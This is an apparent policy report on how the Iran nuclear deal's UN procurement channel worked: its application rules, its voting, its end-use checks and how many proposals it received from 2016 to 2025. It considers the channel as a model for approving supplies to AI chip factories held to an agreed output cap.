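# The Iran deal's procurement channel as a model for approving supplies to capped chip fabs

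## The Iran deal's import controls and the idea of a capped chip fab

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) is the nuclear agreement Iran concluded in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others lifted economic sanctions in return. The deal's procurement channel required states to get approval from the UN Security Council before anyone supplied Iran with certain nuclear goods, or with certain industrial goods that a nuclear programme could also use. A similar system might hold a chip factory to an agreed level of output by controlling the machines, chemicals and services it buys.

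### What the deal limited

Most of the limits concern uranium enrichment. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A gas centrifuge raises that share by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. One centrifuge enriches little uranium, so an enrichment plant links hundreds or thousands of them. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, and weapons need about 90%. The same kind of centrifuge can produce both, so the negotiators cared a great deal about how many Iran had.

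The agreement allowed Iran 5,060 installed centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, for ten years (*2015 Final Nuclear Deal*, 2015, hosted by the United States Institute of Peace). Before the deal, Iran's plant at Natanz alone had held over 16,000 centrifuges, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. For fifteen years, Iran would enrich uranium only at Natanz and only up to 3.67%, and would keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. Fordow, its other enrichment plant, would become a research centre. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), a think tank, these limits together raised Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough material for one weapon, from roughly two months to a year.

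So the deal capped capacity (the machines), output (the stockpile) and the quality of that output. It let Iran replace failed centrifuges only with others of the same type, which kept repairs from becoming upgrades. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checked all this on site. The Carnegie Endowment noted that each of their quarterly reports up to October 2017 confirmed that Iran had kept to the centrifuge limit.

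### Why a limit on enrichment needed a gate on imports

Counting centrifuges at Natanz does not show whether Iran has others elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service judged in *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) that if Iran wanted weapons material, it would probably use covert facilities, because the IAEA would almost certainly detect an attempt to produce it at a declared one. The Carnegie Endowment reported that many experts consider undeclared centrifuge plants the hardest thing for the IAEA to find.

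Iran's record gave some grounds for this worry. Albright (2015), who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, told the US Congress that Iran had built Natanz and Fordow in secret and had relied heavily on illegal purchases abroad. According to the Washington Institute, a Middle East policy think tank, Iranian buyers set up front companies, claimed their orders were for university research or ordinary commerce, and moved components through third countries. These methods went back to the 1990s.

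If Iran wanted to build a hidden plant while the deal was in force, it would need new centrifuges. The IAEA already watched the uranium mines, the workshops for centrifuge parts and the store of surplus machines, and the Carnegie Endowment expected that any diversion from these sites would risk almost immediate discovery. Building new centrifuges takes high-strength materials, precision tools and electronics, much of which Iran had been buying from abroad. Anyone who could see those purchases would have a chance of learning about the plant before it started running.

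The Institute for Science and International Security made this case during the negotiations, in *Provisions to Limit Future Iranian Illicit Procurements for Its Nuclear Programs*. It feared secret sites, secret advances in centrifuge design, and stockpiling. Iran could stockpile parts during the deal, without any hidden plant, and expand very quickly once it left. Albright and Stricker (2017), in *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*, later wrote that the channel was meant to prevent the same things, and noted that inspectors find such stockpiling hard to detect even with wide access rights.

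A procurement channel does not physically stop smuggling, but it makes a violation easier to prove once someone discovers the purchase. Because a legal route exists, importing a listed item any other way is itself a breach, and nobody has to prove that the item was meant for a centrifuge. How much protection this gives depends on how much the state can make at home. Iran assembled its own centrifuges, so the channel had to control mostly the materials and machine tools used to make them.

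### The Security Council's part

Iran's own promise to buy through the channel could not bind a machine-tool dealer in a country outside the deal. For that the participants needed the Security Council, which on 20 July 2015 unanimously adopted the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*. The resolution endorsed the JCPOA and set out the end of the earlier UN sanctions. In their place it put a narrower set of restrictions that bound "all States without exception", among them the requirement of prior approval, case by case, for nuclear and dual-use supplies. (A dual-use item has both civilian and weapons-related uses.)

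The requirement covered technical assistance, training, finance, brokering and other services connected with the supply, manufacture or use of a listed item, as well as the goods themselves. A foreign technician who came to repair a listed machine could need approval, as the machine did.

States sent their proposals to the Council. The Joint Commission, the body of JCPOA participants that oversaw the deal, recommended approval or refusal through a Procurement Working Group in Vienna, in which Iran had a seat. The channel opened on 16 January 2016, the day sanctions relief began, and was to lapse on 18 October 2025.

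The procurement channel closed slightly earlier, at least on one reading of the law. Under Resolution 2231's "snapback" procedure, if a state in the deal complained of "significant non-performance", the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief, and any permanent member could veto that vote. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. Under the resolution, their return also ended the paragraphs that the channel relied on. Russia and China deny that the snapback was lawful. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reported that in September 2026 they ended the mandate for independent monitoring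 of the restored sanctions. The dispute hardly matters for the channel, which would have expired three weeks after the snapback anyway.

The participants also declared that the JCPOA set no precedent for any other state, and the Council repeated this in the resolution. Other governments therefore cannot cite the deal as a legal precedent, but negotiators in another field can still borrow its design.

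### What the lists contain

Officials who control imports this way need a list of the items that require approval. The JCPOA adopted two lists from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a group of exporting countries that agree on common rules for nuclear trade.

Part 1, the "trigger list", covers items with a plain nuclear purpose, such as reactors and complete centrifuges (Stewart 2016, *The Iranian nuclear procurement channel*). The list gets its name because exporting these items triggers a demand for international safeguards in the receiving country. Part 2 covers dual-use items. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) added it in 1992–1993, with some 65 items at first, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a London-based organisation that works on treaty verification. Under the NSG's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use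 Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), the test for this second list is whether an item could make "a major contribution" to a nuclear explosive or to fuel-making outside safeguards.

Part 2 lists carbon fibre, which is used in aircraft and in rotors, the fast-spinning tubes inside centrifuges. It also lists filament-winding machines, which wind the fibre into tubes and other hollow shapes, and certain pressure transducers, sensors that a petrochemical plant and an enrichment plant may both need. An official cannot judge an order for such items from the product description. The official needs to know who will use them and where, so the channel covered civilian buyers in Iran as well as the nuclear programme.

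The lists were known to be incomplete. Stewart notes that most of the Iranian procurement cases that had reached the UN's panel of experts since the first UN sanctions in 2006 involved goods on neither list. Resolution 2231 therefore included a catch-all that required approval for any other item the exporting state thought could contribute to forbidden work. A catch-all depends on the exporter's alertness and good faith, and a list for chip factories would probably have the same problem.

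### How a fab makes chips

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. One wafer holds a few dozen of the largest AI chips or hundreds of smaller ones, and the fab builds the circuits of all of them at the same time, layer by layer.

For each patterned layer, the fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the coating. A developing liquid then washes away part of the photoresist, and other machines etch or otherwise alter the material left bare. The fab strips off the rest of the photoresist and starts on the next layer. A wafer of advanced chips goes through this loop dozens of times and spends months in the fab.

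Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns directly, which requires light of very short wavelength. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer wavelengths and print most of the coarser layers. A fab without EUV can still print some fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but this adds steps and usually produces more faulty chips.

A lithography machine is a rare and very large purchase, and it limits how many wafers the fab can expose in a month. After delivery it joins the installed base, the industry's term for machines already working in customers' fabs. Its parts wear out, and service engineers, often the manufacturer's own staff, install, adjust and repair it. The fab uses up some photoresist at every exposure, so demand for photoresist, unlike demand for machines, parts and servicing, rises and falls with the number of wafers.

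A supplier state can keep a fab from growing by withholding new machines, but the machines already there keep running. Withholding spare parts and service affects those machines too, though slowly and not very predictably. Photoresist use tracks production most closely, so photoresist deliveries might serve as a rough measure of output if the fab had no hidden stock and no second source.

### What a capped fab would be

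A capped fab operates under an agreement that limits its output, such as chips or wafers per month, or its capacity, such as the number of installed machines. The JCPOA used both kinds of cap for uranium, allowing Iran to stockpile up to 300 kg of enriched uranium and to enrich with up to 5,060 centrifuges.

The case for such limits comes from people who fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the dangers as loss of human control over AI systems, misuse by malicious actors, war between rival states and an extreme concentration of power. Barnett and his colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on risks from advanced AI, want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI activities. They see computing hardware as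 the main place to intervene, because developers need many advanced chips and these come from only dozens of advanced fabs. The paper cites forecasts that the computing power available for AI would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

One plan from Barnett and colleagues is a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. They argue that fabs are so costly, large and fragile that rival states could easily verify a halt for themselves. A cap is milder but probably harder to verify, because an idle fab looks different from a busy one, while a fab somewhat above its permitted output may look much like one at the limit. Barnett and colleagues do mention inspections to hold a fab to a maximum number of chips. Separately, they propose controlling equipment such as EUV machines and materials such as silicon wafers, which they rate as technically feasible only with significant further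 effort.

A cap on new chips slows the growth of computing power, but it doesn't limit the chips that already exist, and better algorithms get more out of each of them. The paper acknowledges much of this, noting that a moratorium's effect depends on how early governments impose it and that limits on existing hardware and algorithmic research would help.

No international agreement currently limits the output of AI chips, and no fab is capped in this sense. Governments license exports of chipmaking machines, which affects who can build a fab and how good it is, but an export licence is one state's decision and sets no agreed limit on production.

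The comparison with Iran is also inexact. At Natanz, inspectors enforced the limit on centrifuges by counting them, and the import controls were mainly there to prevent a second, hidden plant and a secret store of parts. Supply approvals for chip fabs could serve the same purpose. More ambitiously, they could also keep a known, working fab at its permitted level of output by matching each delivery of machines, parts, photoresist and service to that level. The procurement channel never had to do this alone, so it leaves open whether approving a fab's purchases is enough to limit its output.

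## How the procurement channel worked, from application to end-use check

Suppose that in 2017 a German company agrees to sell a computer-controlled machine tool to an Iranian pump maker with its head office in Tehran and its factory in Tabriz. The tool cuts metal accurately enough to fall under Part 2 of the NSG lists, which means it could make centrifuge parts as well as pump housings. The contract also includes five years of maintenance by the German company's engineers. The rules that would have governed this hypothetical sale are public.

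Most of the channel's rules are in paragraph 2 of Annex B to Resolution 2231 and section 6 of the JCPOA's *Annex IV*, published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Annex IV created the Joint Commission and its Procurement Working Group. The Joint Commission (2016) added working procedures and model forms two days before the channel opened, and revised them in May and September of that year. The Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017), a later guide for exporting states, has the last version of the practical details.

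### What needed approval

A state needed the Security Council's advance approval to supply Iran with any item on either NSG list. The rule covered supplies from the state's territory, by its nationals, or on ships and aircraft under its flag, wherever the goods came from. A German citizen who sold a Japanese machine tool to Iran from an office in Dubai would therefore have needed approval.

The catch-all for unlisted items is worded slightly differently in Annex B and Annex IV. The UN Security Council limited the Annex B version to items that a state thought could contribute to enrichment, heavy-water work or reprocessing (the separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel) in breach of the JCPOA. The Annex IV version extends to any activity inconsistent with the JCPOA. An unlisted item useful only for designing the explosive part of a weapon would therefore need approval under Annex IV but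 apparently not under Annex B. The application form follows the Annex B wording.

The rule covered related services, so the Tabriz sale also needed approval for the maintenance contract, any training for the pump maker's operators, and any loan to pay for the tool. The rule also covered some investments, because a country can get nuclear material and know-how by buying into a business abroad. A government had to seek approval before letting Iran or an Iranian-controlled company acquire a stake in uranium mining on its territory, or in a business there that produced or used Part 1 nuclear materials and technology.

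There were two groups of exemptions, each with its own rule on notice.

The first exemption covered light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant and are the standard type for generating electricity. States could supply equipment for these reactors, finished fuel assemblies containing low-enriched uranium, and any Part 2 item for use only in them without approval, but had to notify the Council within ten days of the supply. If the German company had sold the same machine tool to a light-water power station for use only in its reactor, Germany would not have needed approval.

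The second group covered three projects that the JCPOA called for: converting two groups of centrifuges at Fordow to make stable isotopes, rebuilding the heavy-water reactor at Arak to a new design, and shipping out Iran's surplus enriched uranium in exchange for natural uranium. States had to notify both the Council and the Joint Commission ten days before they acted. Albright and Stricker (2016), in *The Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*, criticised the exemptions for Fordow and Arak as troubling compromises and called the Fordow plant highly sensitive. The participants were already overseeing these projects together, so a separate review would have partly duplicated that work. But the exemption meant that nobody outside the projects could vote on the specific goods supplied to them.

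Listed items needed approval even for a short stay in Iran. If the German company wanted to show its tool at a Tehran trade fair and then take it home, Germany still had to submit a full proposal with an Iranian certificate, though the working group said it would try to decide faster on goods for exhibitions. Under the same rule, a listed measuring instrument that a service engineer carried into Iran for a week would have needed approval, but the group made no commitment to try to speed up that decision.

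The requirement would have ended early if the IAEA had formally concluded that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful use. States would then have had to give only ten working days' notice of each transfer. The IAEA never reached that conclusion.

### The application

Only states could submit proposals to the UN Security Council, which did not answer enquiries from companies. The German company therefore first had to persuade its own licensing authority, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, to take the sale forward.

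Each exporting country therefore needed its own procedure for turning a company's request into a national proposal. The Wisconsin Project's *New Guidance on U.N. Procurement Channel Raises Larger Questions about Iran Deal Enforcement*, an early 2016 critique by a non-proliferation research group, doubted that many countries had had time to set one up. Germany did set one up. According to the VCDNP's *JCPOA Procurement Channel* (2018), an account of a meeting at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, the German office began requiring the Iranian end-use certificate during its own administrative checks. German officials also advised other exporters to plan for post-delivery checks while still preparing the application.

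Germany then emailed its proposal to the Security Council. Some of the information had to be there from the start:

- a description of the item
- the name, address, telephone number and email address of the exporter and the importer, and of the end-user if this was a different company
- a statement of what the item was for and where the end-user would use it
- the signed end-use certificate.

Germany could supply the export licence number, contract date and transport details later, but had to do so before the tool was shipped. The form also had optional fields for the price and technical documents.

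The Joint Commission's guidance reflects the problems its members expected. Applicants could not describe an item only as "tools" or by its product name, because reviewers had to see why it met the technical limits on the control list. They also had to give the place where the item would actually be used. For the pump maker, that meant the factory in Tabriz, even if the Tehran office had signed the order. Applicants listed brokers, freight forwarders and other intermediaries on a separate sheet and explained the role of each. These requirements matched the risks posed by Iran's old buying methods, in which a front company placed the order and the goods went somewhere else.

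An incomplete proposal would probably fail, though the state could resubmit it under the same reference number. The Procurement Working Group also warned that a state might have to start again if it changed the item, the quantity, the companies or the end use during the review. New transport details required only an update.

One proposal could cover several items, as well as services, and the working group decided on the whole package at once. The guidance told states to put an export and its maintenance into a single application, so Germany could have obtained approval for the tool and the five-year contract together. Payments, freight and insurance directly connected with an approved sale needed no separate vote, as long as Germany reported them to the Council beforehand. When several countries took part, the first one to need approval applied for all of them.

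Spare parts were more awkward, because a state had to submit a new proposal for any additional item it had not identified in the first one. If the tool's measuring system failed in the third year and the replacement was itself a listed item, the engineers could bring it only if Germany had named that part in 2017. Otherwise the pump maker would wait for a complete new review with its machine idle. An ordinary bearing, on neither list, would not itself need approval unless German officials judged it risky. These rules gave exporters good reason to predict at the outset every part that might break.

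A state unsure whether it needed to apply could ask the working group, which aimed to reply within nine working days. The group could advise on whether an item fell under the rules and whether an application was complete, but it would not give a preliminary view on approval.

### The end-use certificate

An end-use certificate was compulsory, but using the model certificate was optional. The end-use certificate had to be on the Iranian authority's official letterhead, and the Joint Commission did not accept digital signatures.

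The Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran signed for purchases by the nuclear programme, and Iran's Ministry of Industry, Mine and Trade signed for civilian purchases, including the pump maker's. The Wisconsin Project, working from early UN guidance, listed the Foreign Ministry as the civilian signatory, but the later official papers list the trade ministry. Even after its September 2016 revision, the Joint Commission's guidance had only a note that Iran would provide the trade ministry's contact details "in due course".

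The pump maker, as end-user, also signed the model form. It had to choose one of four descriptions: it would use the tool as received, build it into another product, resell it to named customers, or have it in Iran only for a trade fair. It promised not to use the tool or any copy of it for weapons of mass destruction, or for any purpose other than the declared one. The ministry then made the same promise on behalf of Iran and added that nobody would transfer the tool to another user inside Iran without Germany's consent.

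Iranian buyers had given suppliers false end uses for years, and a signed certificate could also be false. But the certificate carried the Iranian government's name as well as the buyer's. If a private company in Tabriz later moved the tool to a centrifuge workshop, Iran would have broken a written promise about a specific machine and address, and its officials could hardly claim they had not known about the purchase.

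### Seven votes and a clock

The Council passed Germany's proposal to the Coordinator of the working group, who represented the EU's foreign policy chief. If the proposal needed translating, UN staff did that before the review period began. Germany could have avoided this step by writing in English, which is both a UN language and the working group's language.

The Coordinator had one working day to send the proposal to the members: China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each had one vote, and the Coordinator had none. Germany would therefore have voted on its own proposal. If the declared use was nuclear, the Coordinator sent a copy to the IAEA, which the group could invite to its meetings as an observer. The IAEA would not have received a copy of the application for the Tabriz tool, because the tool's declared use was civilian and non-nuclear.

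From that point, each member had 20 working days to approve, reject or ask for more time. A request for more time added 10 working days, unless someone had already objected. The Coordinator recommended approval as soon as all seven members had approved.

A member's failure to reply by day 20 did not yet count as consent. But under Annex IV, if no member had objected by the end of day 30, the Coordinator had to recommend approval, no matter how many had not replied.

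If any member objected to a proposal, the recommendation was to refuse it, unless at least two members asked within five working days for the Joint Commission to review the case. The Commission then had ten working days to decide by consensus. The same governments sat on the Commission, including the one that had objected, so the proposal could be approved only if that government changed its mind, which in effect gave each of the seven members a veto.

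Annex IV lets five of the eight JCPOA participants decide disputes over inspectors' access to suspicious sites, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access even if they voted together. The negotiators did not adopt a majority rule for procurement. It would have made it harder for one government to hold up legitimate trade, but it would also have let the others approve a sale that the United States, for example, considered dangerous.

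The members had little written guidance on how to vote. In the resolution, the UN Security Council asked the Commission to review proposals "with a view to recommending approval" where they were consistent with the deal. This wording leans towards approval but sets no limit on acceptable risk. The Commission could recommend only approval or refusal, so it had no formal way to approve a tool but refuse its maintenance, or to approve two machines out of three.

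An objector didn't have to publish its reasons either. It "should" give the Commission relevant information, as far as it could without revealing secrets, and it "may" send questions for the applicant to answer in a new proposal. This suited a government whose doubts about the pump maker came from intelligence, but it was less helpful to an exporter trying to find out what to fix.

The table gives the total working days for four paths the proposal could take, assuming no translation. Each total includes one day for the Coordinator to circulate the proposal, one day to send the result to New York, and five for the Security Council.

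| Course of the proposal | Working days | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All seven approve, the last of them on day 20 | 1 + 20 + 1 + 5 | 27 |
| One member asks for more time, and nobody objects by day 30 | 1 + 30 + 1 + 5 | 37 |
| One member objects by day 20, and there is no review | 1 + 20 + 5 + 1 + 5 | 32 |
| One member objects during the extension, and the Joint Commission reviews the case | 1 + 30 + 5 + 10 + 1 + 5 | 52 |

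So an uncontested approval took a little over five weeks if the members used their normal 20 days, and a fully contested case took a little over ten. Neither figure is quite a hard limit. If all seven members had approved within the first five days, approval would have taken 12 working days. Annex IV gave the Coordinator at most 45 working days to report the result of a contested case, so the maximum was 51 if the Coordinator kept strictly to that deadline.

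Actual times fell inside this range. The UN Security Council's *Implementation of Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2017), a briefing for member states, gives the time from submission to notification as 46 calendar days, or about 33 working days. The VCDNP account gives an average of about 50 days, on top of the national licensing process, so the German company would have waited for its own government as well as for the UN.

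Such a delay is tolerable for a machine tool, which may take months to build, but it may not be for an urgent repair. The rules had no fast track for breakdowns.

### What Iran's seat gave it

Iran voted on its own purchases, but its vote was of limited use for getting them approved, since a single objection from any other member was enough for a refusal. The proposal then went to the Security Council, where Iran had no seat.

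Iran could veto a sale to an Iranian company, but it rarely needed to. Every proposal had to include a certificate from an Iranian authority, so officials could stop a purchase they opposed by declining to sign.

The seat also gave Iran more practical advantages. Iran saw every proposal and learned how each member had voted, because the Coordinator forwarded the votes to all the members. It could make one of the two requests needed for a review, so it needed only one other government's support to bring an objection before the Joint Commission. Because the Commission adopted and changed its procedures by consensus, the other members could not tighten them without Iran's agreement.

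Because Iran sat in the group, an official from another government who suspected that the pump maker was a front could not explain why to all the members without also telling Iran. The allowance for confidential information helped, but the objector still had to choose between giving a weak public reason and exposing a source. However, a state that accepts limits on its purchases will want some assurance that its rivals aren't refusing ordinary industrial goods out of spite, and a seat in the group at least lets it see which of them keep refusing.

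### The Security Council's five days

The Joint Commission made recommendations, but the Security Council had the final decision. Under an unusual rule in paragraph 16 of the resolution, a recommendation took effect unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days, so the machine tool could be approved without a Council vote.

Any member could ask for a vote to reject the recommendation, according to the UN Security Council's note on its working arrangements, *Security Council tasks under Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2016). That member was expected to explain its reasons and could call an informal meeting, but neither step paused the five-day period.

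Rejecting a recommendation required a Council resolution, which needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Any permanent member could therefore protect a recommendation by vetoing its rejection. All five had seats in the working group when the channel opened, so they had already consented, or at least not objected, to any approval that reached the Council. This made a rejection very unlikely. Council members outside the JCPOA could send information and opinions on a proposal while the Commission was reviewing it, and this was probably their best chance to influence the result.

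The rule protected refusals in the same way. If the United Kingdom had objected to the Tabriz sale, the Council would have received a recommendation to refuse it, and the United Kingdom could have vetoed any attempt to reject that recommendation.

The Council kept more control over missile technology. It had to permit each transfer itself, and the Joint Commission took no part. The UN Security Council's *Implementation of Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2016), an earlier briefing for member states, shows this as a separate route with no recommendation step. Under the Council's working arrangements, these proposals would normally also have been approved if no member objected for at least five working days, but a single objection could prevent that. Any vote that followed was on whether to permit the transfer, so a permanent member could veto the approval. An item on both the missile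 list and an NSG list went through the procurement channel.

The arrangement gave the working group most of the power, which became a problem for the United States when it withdrew from the deal. According to a Joint Commission report that Sekeris (2025) forwarded in *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council*, the group had worked without the United States since 9 May 2018. The United States kept its permanent seat on the Council but lost its vote in Vienna. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel* explained that the United States now had to rely on the remaining members to reject a worrying application, and that only a Council resolution could undo an approval. The United States could not reverse an approval with its veto, which only blocks resolutions.

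After five working days without a rejection, the Council sent Germany a letter of approval with a reference number. The exporter could send a copy with the shipment and show it to customs officers. Germany then had ten days from the Tabriz tool's delivery to notify both the Council and the IAEA.

### Who could see the application

Six other governments would have learned from Germany's proposal who was buying the machine, what it could do and perhaps what it cost. Several of those countries have their own machine-tool makers. An unscrupulous official could have passed the details to a domestic competitor, or delayed the sale while that competitor made an offer.

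The participants tried to prevent this in the Joint Commission's *Statement on Confidentiality*. They promised not to use the information in proposals for commercial advantage and to respect the owners' proprietary rights. Each government also agreed to guard against unauthorised disclosure, with physical security if necessary. The Coordinator marked the files "PWG in Confidence". The statement has no penalty for a breach and no procedure for a company that suspects one, so its protection depended on the participants' own laws and on their wish to keep the channel working.

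Members of the Security Council had to keep the documents confidential too. Every six months the Joint Commission gave the Council a list of proposals and their status, but outsiders could not read the applications. The Wisconsin Project saw this as part of a wider loss of transparency. Before the deal, a UN panel of experts had investigated and reported on suspected breaches of the Iran sanctions. The deal dissolved the panel, which the Wisconsin Project said was a response to Iranian demands, and the channel had no investigators to replace it.

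Some secrecy was probably unavoidable, because companies would not have wanted their customers' details made public. But investigators could have worked with confidential files, as the old panel did in part, so the need for secrecy does not explain why nobody took over the panel's job.

### Checks after delivery

The deal provided for two different checks once an item had reached Iran, depending on which list it came from.

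For Part 1 items, the plainly nuclear goods, Iran had to give the IAEA access to the place of intended use. The IAEA already had inspectors in Iran, who could check a delivery against Iran's declared nuclear activities.

For Part 2 items, Iran had to let the exporting state verify the end use, so Germany had the right to check on the tool in Tabriz. The IAEA would have learned of the delivery from Germany's notice, but section 6 of Annex IV gave it no right to visit the pump factory. If its inspectors suspected nuclear work there, they would have had to rely on the deal's separate access rules.

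In Annex B, the UN Security Council required the supplying state to have obtained a right to verify the use and location of "any supplied item", including Part 1 goods and unlisted goods under the catch-all, and to be able to exercise that right effectively. But in Annex IV and on the model certificate, Iran's standing promise to admit the exporting state covered only Part 2 items. So a state that sent an unlisted item through the channel had to negotiate its own right of access.

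Germany ticked a box on the application form to confirm that it had the right to check how the goods were used, and it could add details. This did not guarantee that it would check. The Joint Commission left the practical arrangements to Germany and Iran. Its procedures did not set a date for the first visit or a number of visits, and they did not require the exporting state to report what it found. A country without suitable experts could ask the Commission to provide some, and the Commission could decide when approving a sale that experts should take part. Otherwise, the thoroughness of the check depended on how much the exporting government cared, and a government keen on the trade had little reason to check closely.

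Even a careful visit would have had limits. A German official in Tabriz could compare the tool's serial number with the contract, look at the parts on the factory floor and ask to see production records. That would be good evidence that the pump maker had not sold the machine or moved it to a hidden workshop, but much weaker evidence about what the machine made at other times, since the same tool can cut both pump housings and centrifuge parts. Materials such as carbon fibre are harder to track because the buyer uses them up, so the official would have to compare purchases with finished products and the remaining stock.

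Neither kind of check applied to services. Once the group had approved the maintenance contract, nobody had to confirm that the engineers had done only the agreed work. The engineers would have seen the machine more often than any official, and might well have noticed if it had moved or if there were unfamiliar parts beside it, but the channel's rules did not require them to tell anyone.

If Germany discovered that the tool was missing, it could take the matter to the Joint Commission under the deal's dispute procedure. An exporting state outside the JCPOA could report the loss to the Security Council, but it needed a participant to open a dispute on its behalf.

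## How the channel performed between 2016 and 2025

Many officials expected a large number of applications when the channel opened, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)*, but they received few. *Letter dated 14 December 2023 from the Security Council Facilitator* (Frazier, 2023) lists 52 proposals from five states in almost eight years. The Security Council had approved 37 and refused 5, and the states concerned had withdrawn the other 10.

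Two sets of six-monthly reports record how many proposals the channel handled. The Joint Commission counted the proposals its working group had reviewed since its last report. The Facilitator, an ambassador whom the Security Council picked each year to run its work on Resolution 2231, added running totals from January 2016. The Facilitator also forwarded the Commission's reports to the Council, so both sets carry ambassadors' names.

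### Fifty-two proposals

The procurement channel received only one proposal in its first six months, which a state submitted on 26 April 2016 and withdrew on 1 June (Oyarzun Marchesi, 2016, *Letter dated 25 July 2016 from the Security Council Facilitator*). The Commission reported in *Letter dated 27 December 2016 from the Security Council Facilitator* (Oyarzun Marchesi, 2016) that two states had submitted five more by the end of the year. The first approvals came on 17 November 2016, ten months after the channel opened. They were for two dual-use proposals submitted six weeks earlier, according to Cardi in *Secondo report del facilitatore per l’implementazione della risoluzione 2231*.

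The channel received more proposals in 2017. Three states submitted ten in the first half of the year, as the Commission reported in *Letter dated 13 June 2017 from the Security Council Facilitator* (Cardi, 2017), and eight more followed in the second half. In *Letter dated 15 December 2017 from the Security Council Facilitator*, Cardi (2017) saw the continued submissions as a sign that states had confidence in the channel.

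Submissions peaked in the half-year to June 2018. The Commission reported 13 proposals from three states in that period (van Oosterom, 2018, *Letter dated 12 June 2018 from the Security Council Facilitator*). The United States left the working group on 9 May 2018, a day after President Trump announced its withdrawal from the JCPOA. The running total in June was 37 proposals (van Oosterom, 2018, *Letter dated 21 June 2018 from the Security Council Facilitator*). The Commission reported that a single state submitted all five new proposals in the second half of the year (van Oosterom, 2018, *Letter dated 30 November 2018 from the Security Council Facilitator*).

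After that the channel was nearly idle. The Commission reported no proposals in the second half of 2019 (Pecsteen de Buytswerve, 2019) and three, all from one state, in the second half of 2020 (Kridelka, 2020). The total had reached 52 proposals by the end of 2022 (United Nations, 2022), and it was the same a year later.

The working group kept meeting anyway. In the report that Sekeris forwarded in May 2025, the Commission said the group had met five times since December, for a total of 99 meetings, and had no proposals under review. It had held 50 of those meetings since early December 2019.

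This table gives the new proposals in each period and their status when the period ended. "Approved" includes proposals that the Commission had recommended for approval but the Council had not yet confirmed.

| Period | New proposals | Proposing states | Status at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July 2016 | 1 | 1 | 1 withdrawn |
| July–December 2016 | 5 | 2 | 3 approved, 2 pending |
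| December 2016–June 2017 | 10 | 3 | 5 approved, 1 withdrawn, 4 pending |
| June–December 2017 | 8 | not stated | 4 approved, 2 refused, 2 withdrawn |
| December 2017–June 2018 | 13 | 3 | 8 approved, 2 withdrawn, 3 pending |
| June–December 2018 | 5 | 1 | 4 approved, 1 pending |
| December 2018–June 2019 | 2* | not stated | not stated |
| June–December 2019 | 0 | 0 | none |
| June–December 2020 | 3 | 1 | 1 approved, 1 withdrawn, 1 pending |
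| Rest of December 2019–June 2022 | 5* | not stated | not stated |
| July 2022–December 2023 | 0 | 0 | none |
| December 2024–May 2025 | 0 | 0 | none |

The running totals since January 2016 are as follows.

| Date | Submitted | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 24 | 16* | 3* | 5* | 0 | 4 |
| June 2018 | 37 | 24 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| December 2018 | 42 | 28 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
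| December 2019 | 44 | 30 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| December 2022 | 52 | 37 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| December 2023 | 52 | 37 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

\* Calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

### What exporters wanted to sell

Most of the proposals were for ordinary industrial trade. Albright and Stricker looked at the first 16, about two thirds of which came from Germany. Six were for Iran's car industry and two for oil and gas. The nuclear, pharmaceutical, dental and cement industries and a manufacturer of aluminium cans accounted for one each. The remaining three were for displays and demonstrations.

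The goods included machine tools, a machine for measuring finished parts, carbon fibre, capacitors, a pump, and frequency changers, which control the speed of electric motors. Some appeared to be equipment that Germany had refused to license before the deal. One approved proposal allowed Russia to pay for Iranian heavy water with uranium concentrate.

Albright and Stricker did not find the list reassuring, because Iran had previously used car, oil and gas, and dental companies as fronts. The reviewers had a few weeks to decide whether an order from a car parts maker, for example, was genuine or another use of the same cover.

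The five refusals understate how much the members stopped. Kazakhstan considered selling Iran 950 tonnes of natural uranium, but according to Albright and Stricker's sources, the other governments advised it not to apply because they would not approve the sale. The reports don't include reasons for the ten withdrawals. Some may have followed similar advice, but an exporter could also withdraw because the buyer had lost interest or the bank had backed out.

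### The American withdrawal

The approval rate barely changed after the working group lost a member, although having one fewer member able to block proposals might have made approval easier. Up to mid-June 2018, 24 of the 34 completed cases (71%) ended in approval, compared with 13 of the 18 completed after that (72%). The Council refused one of the three proposals pending in June 2018, and the state that had submitted the other two withdrew them. These numbers are small, but they give no sign that the remaining members had begun to approve everything.

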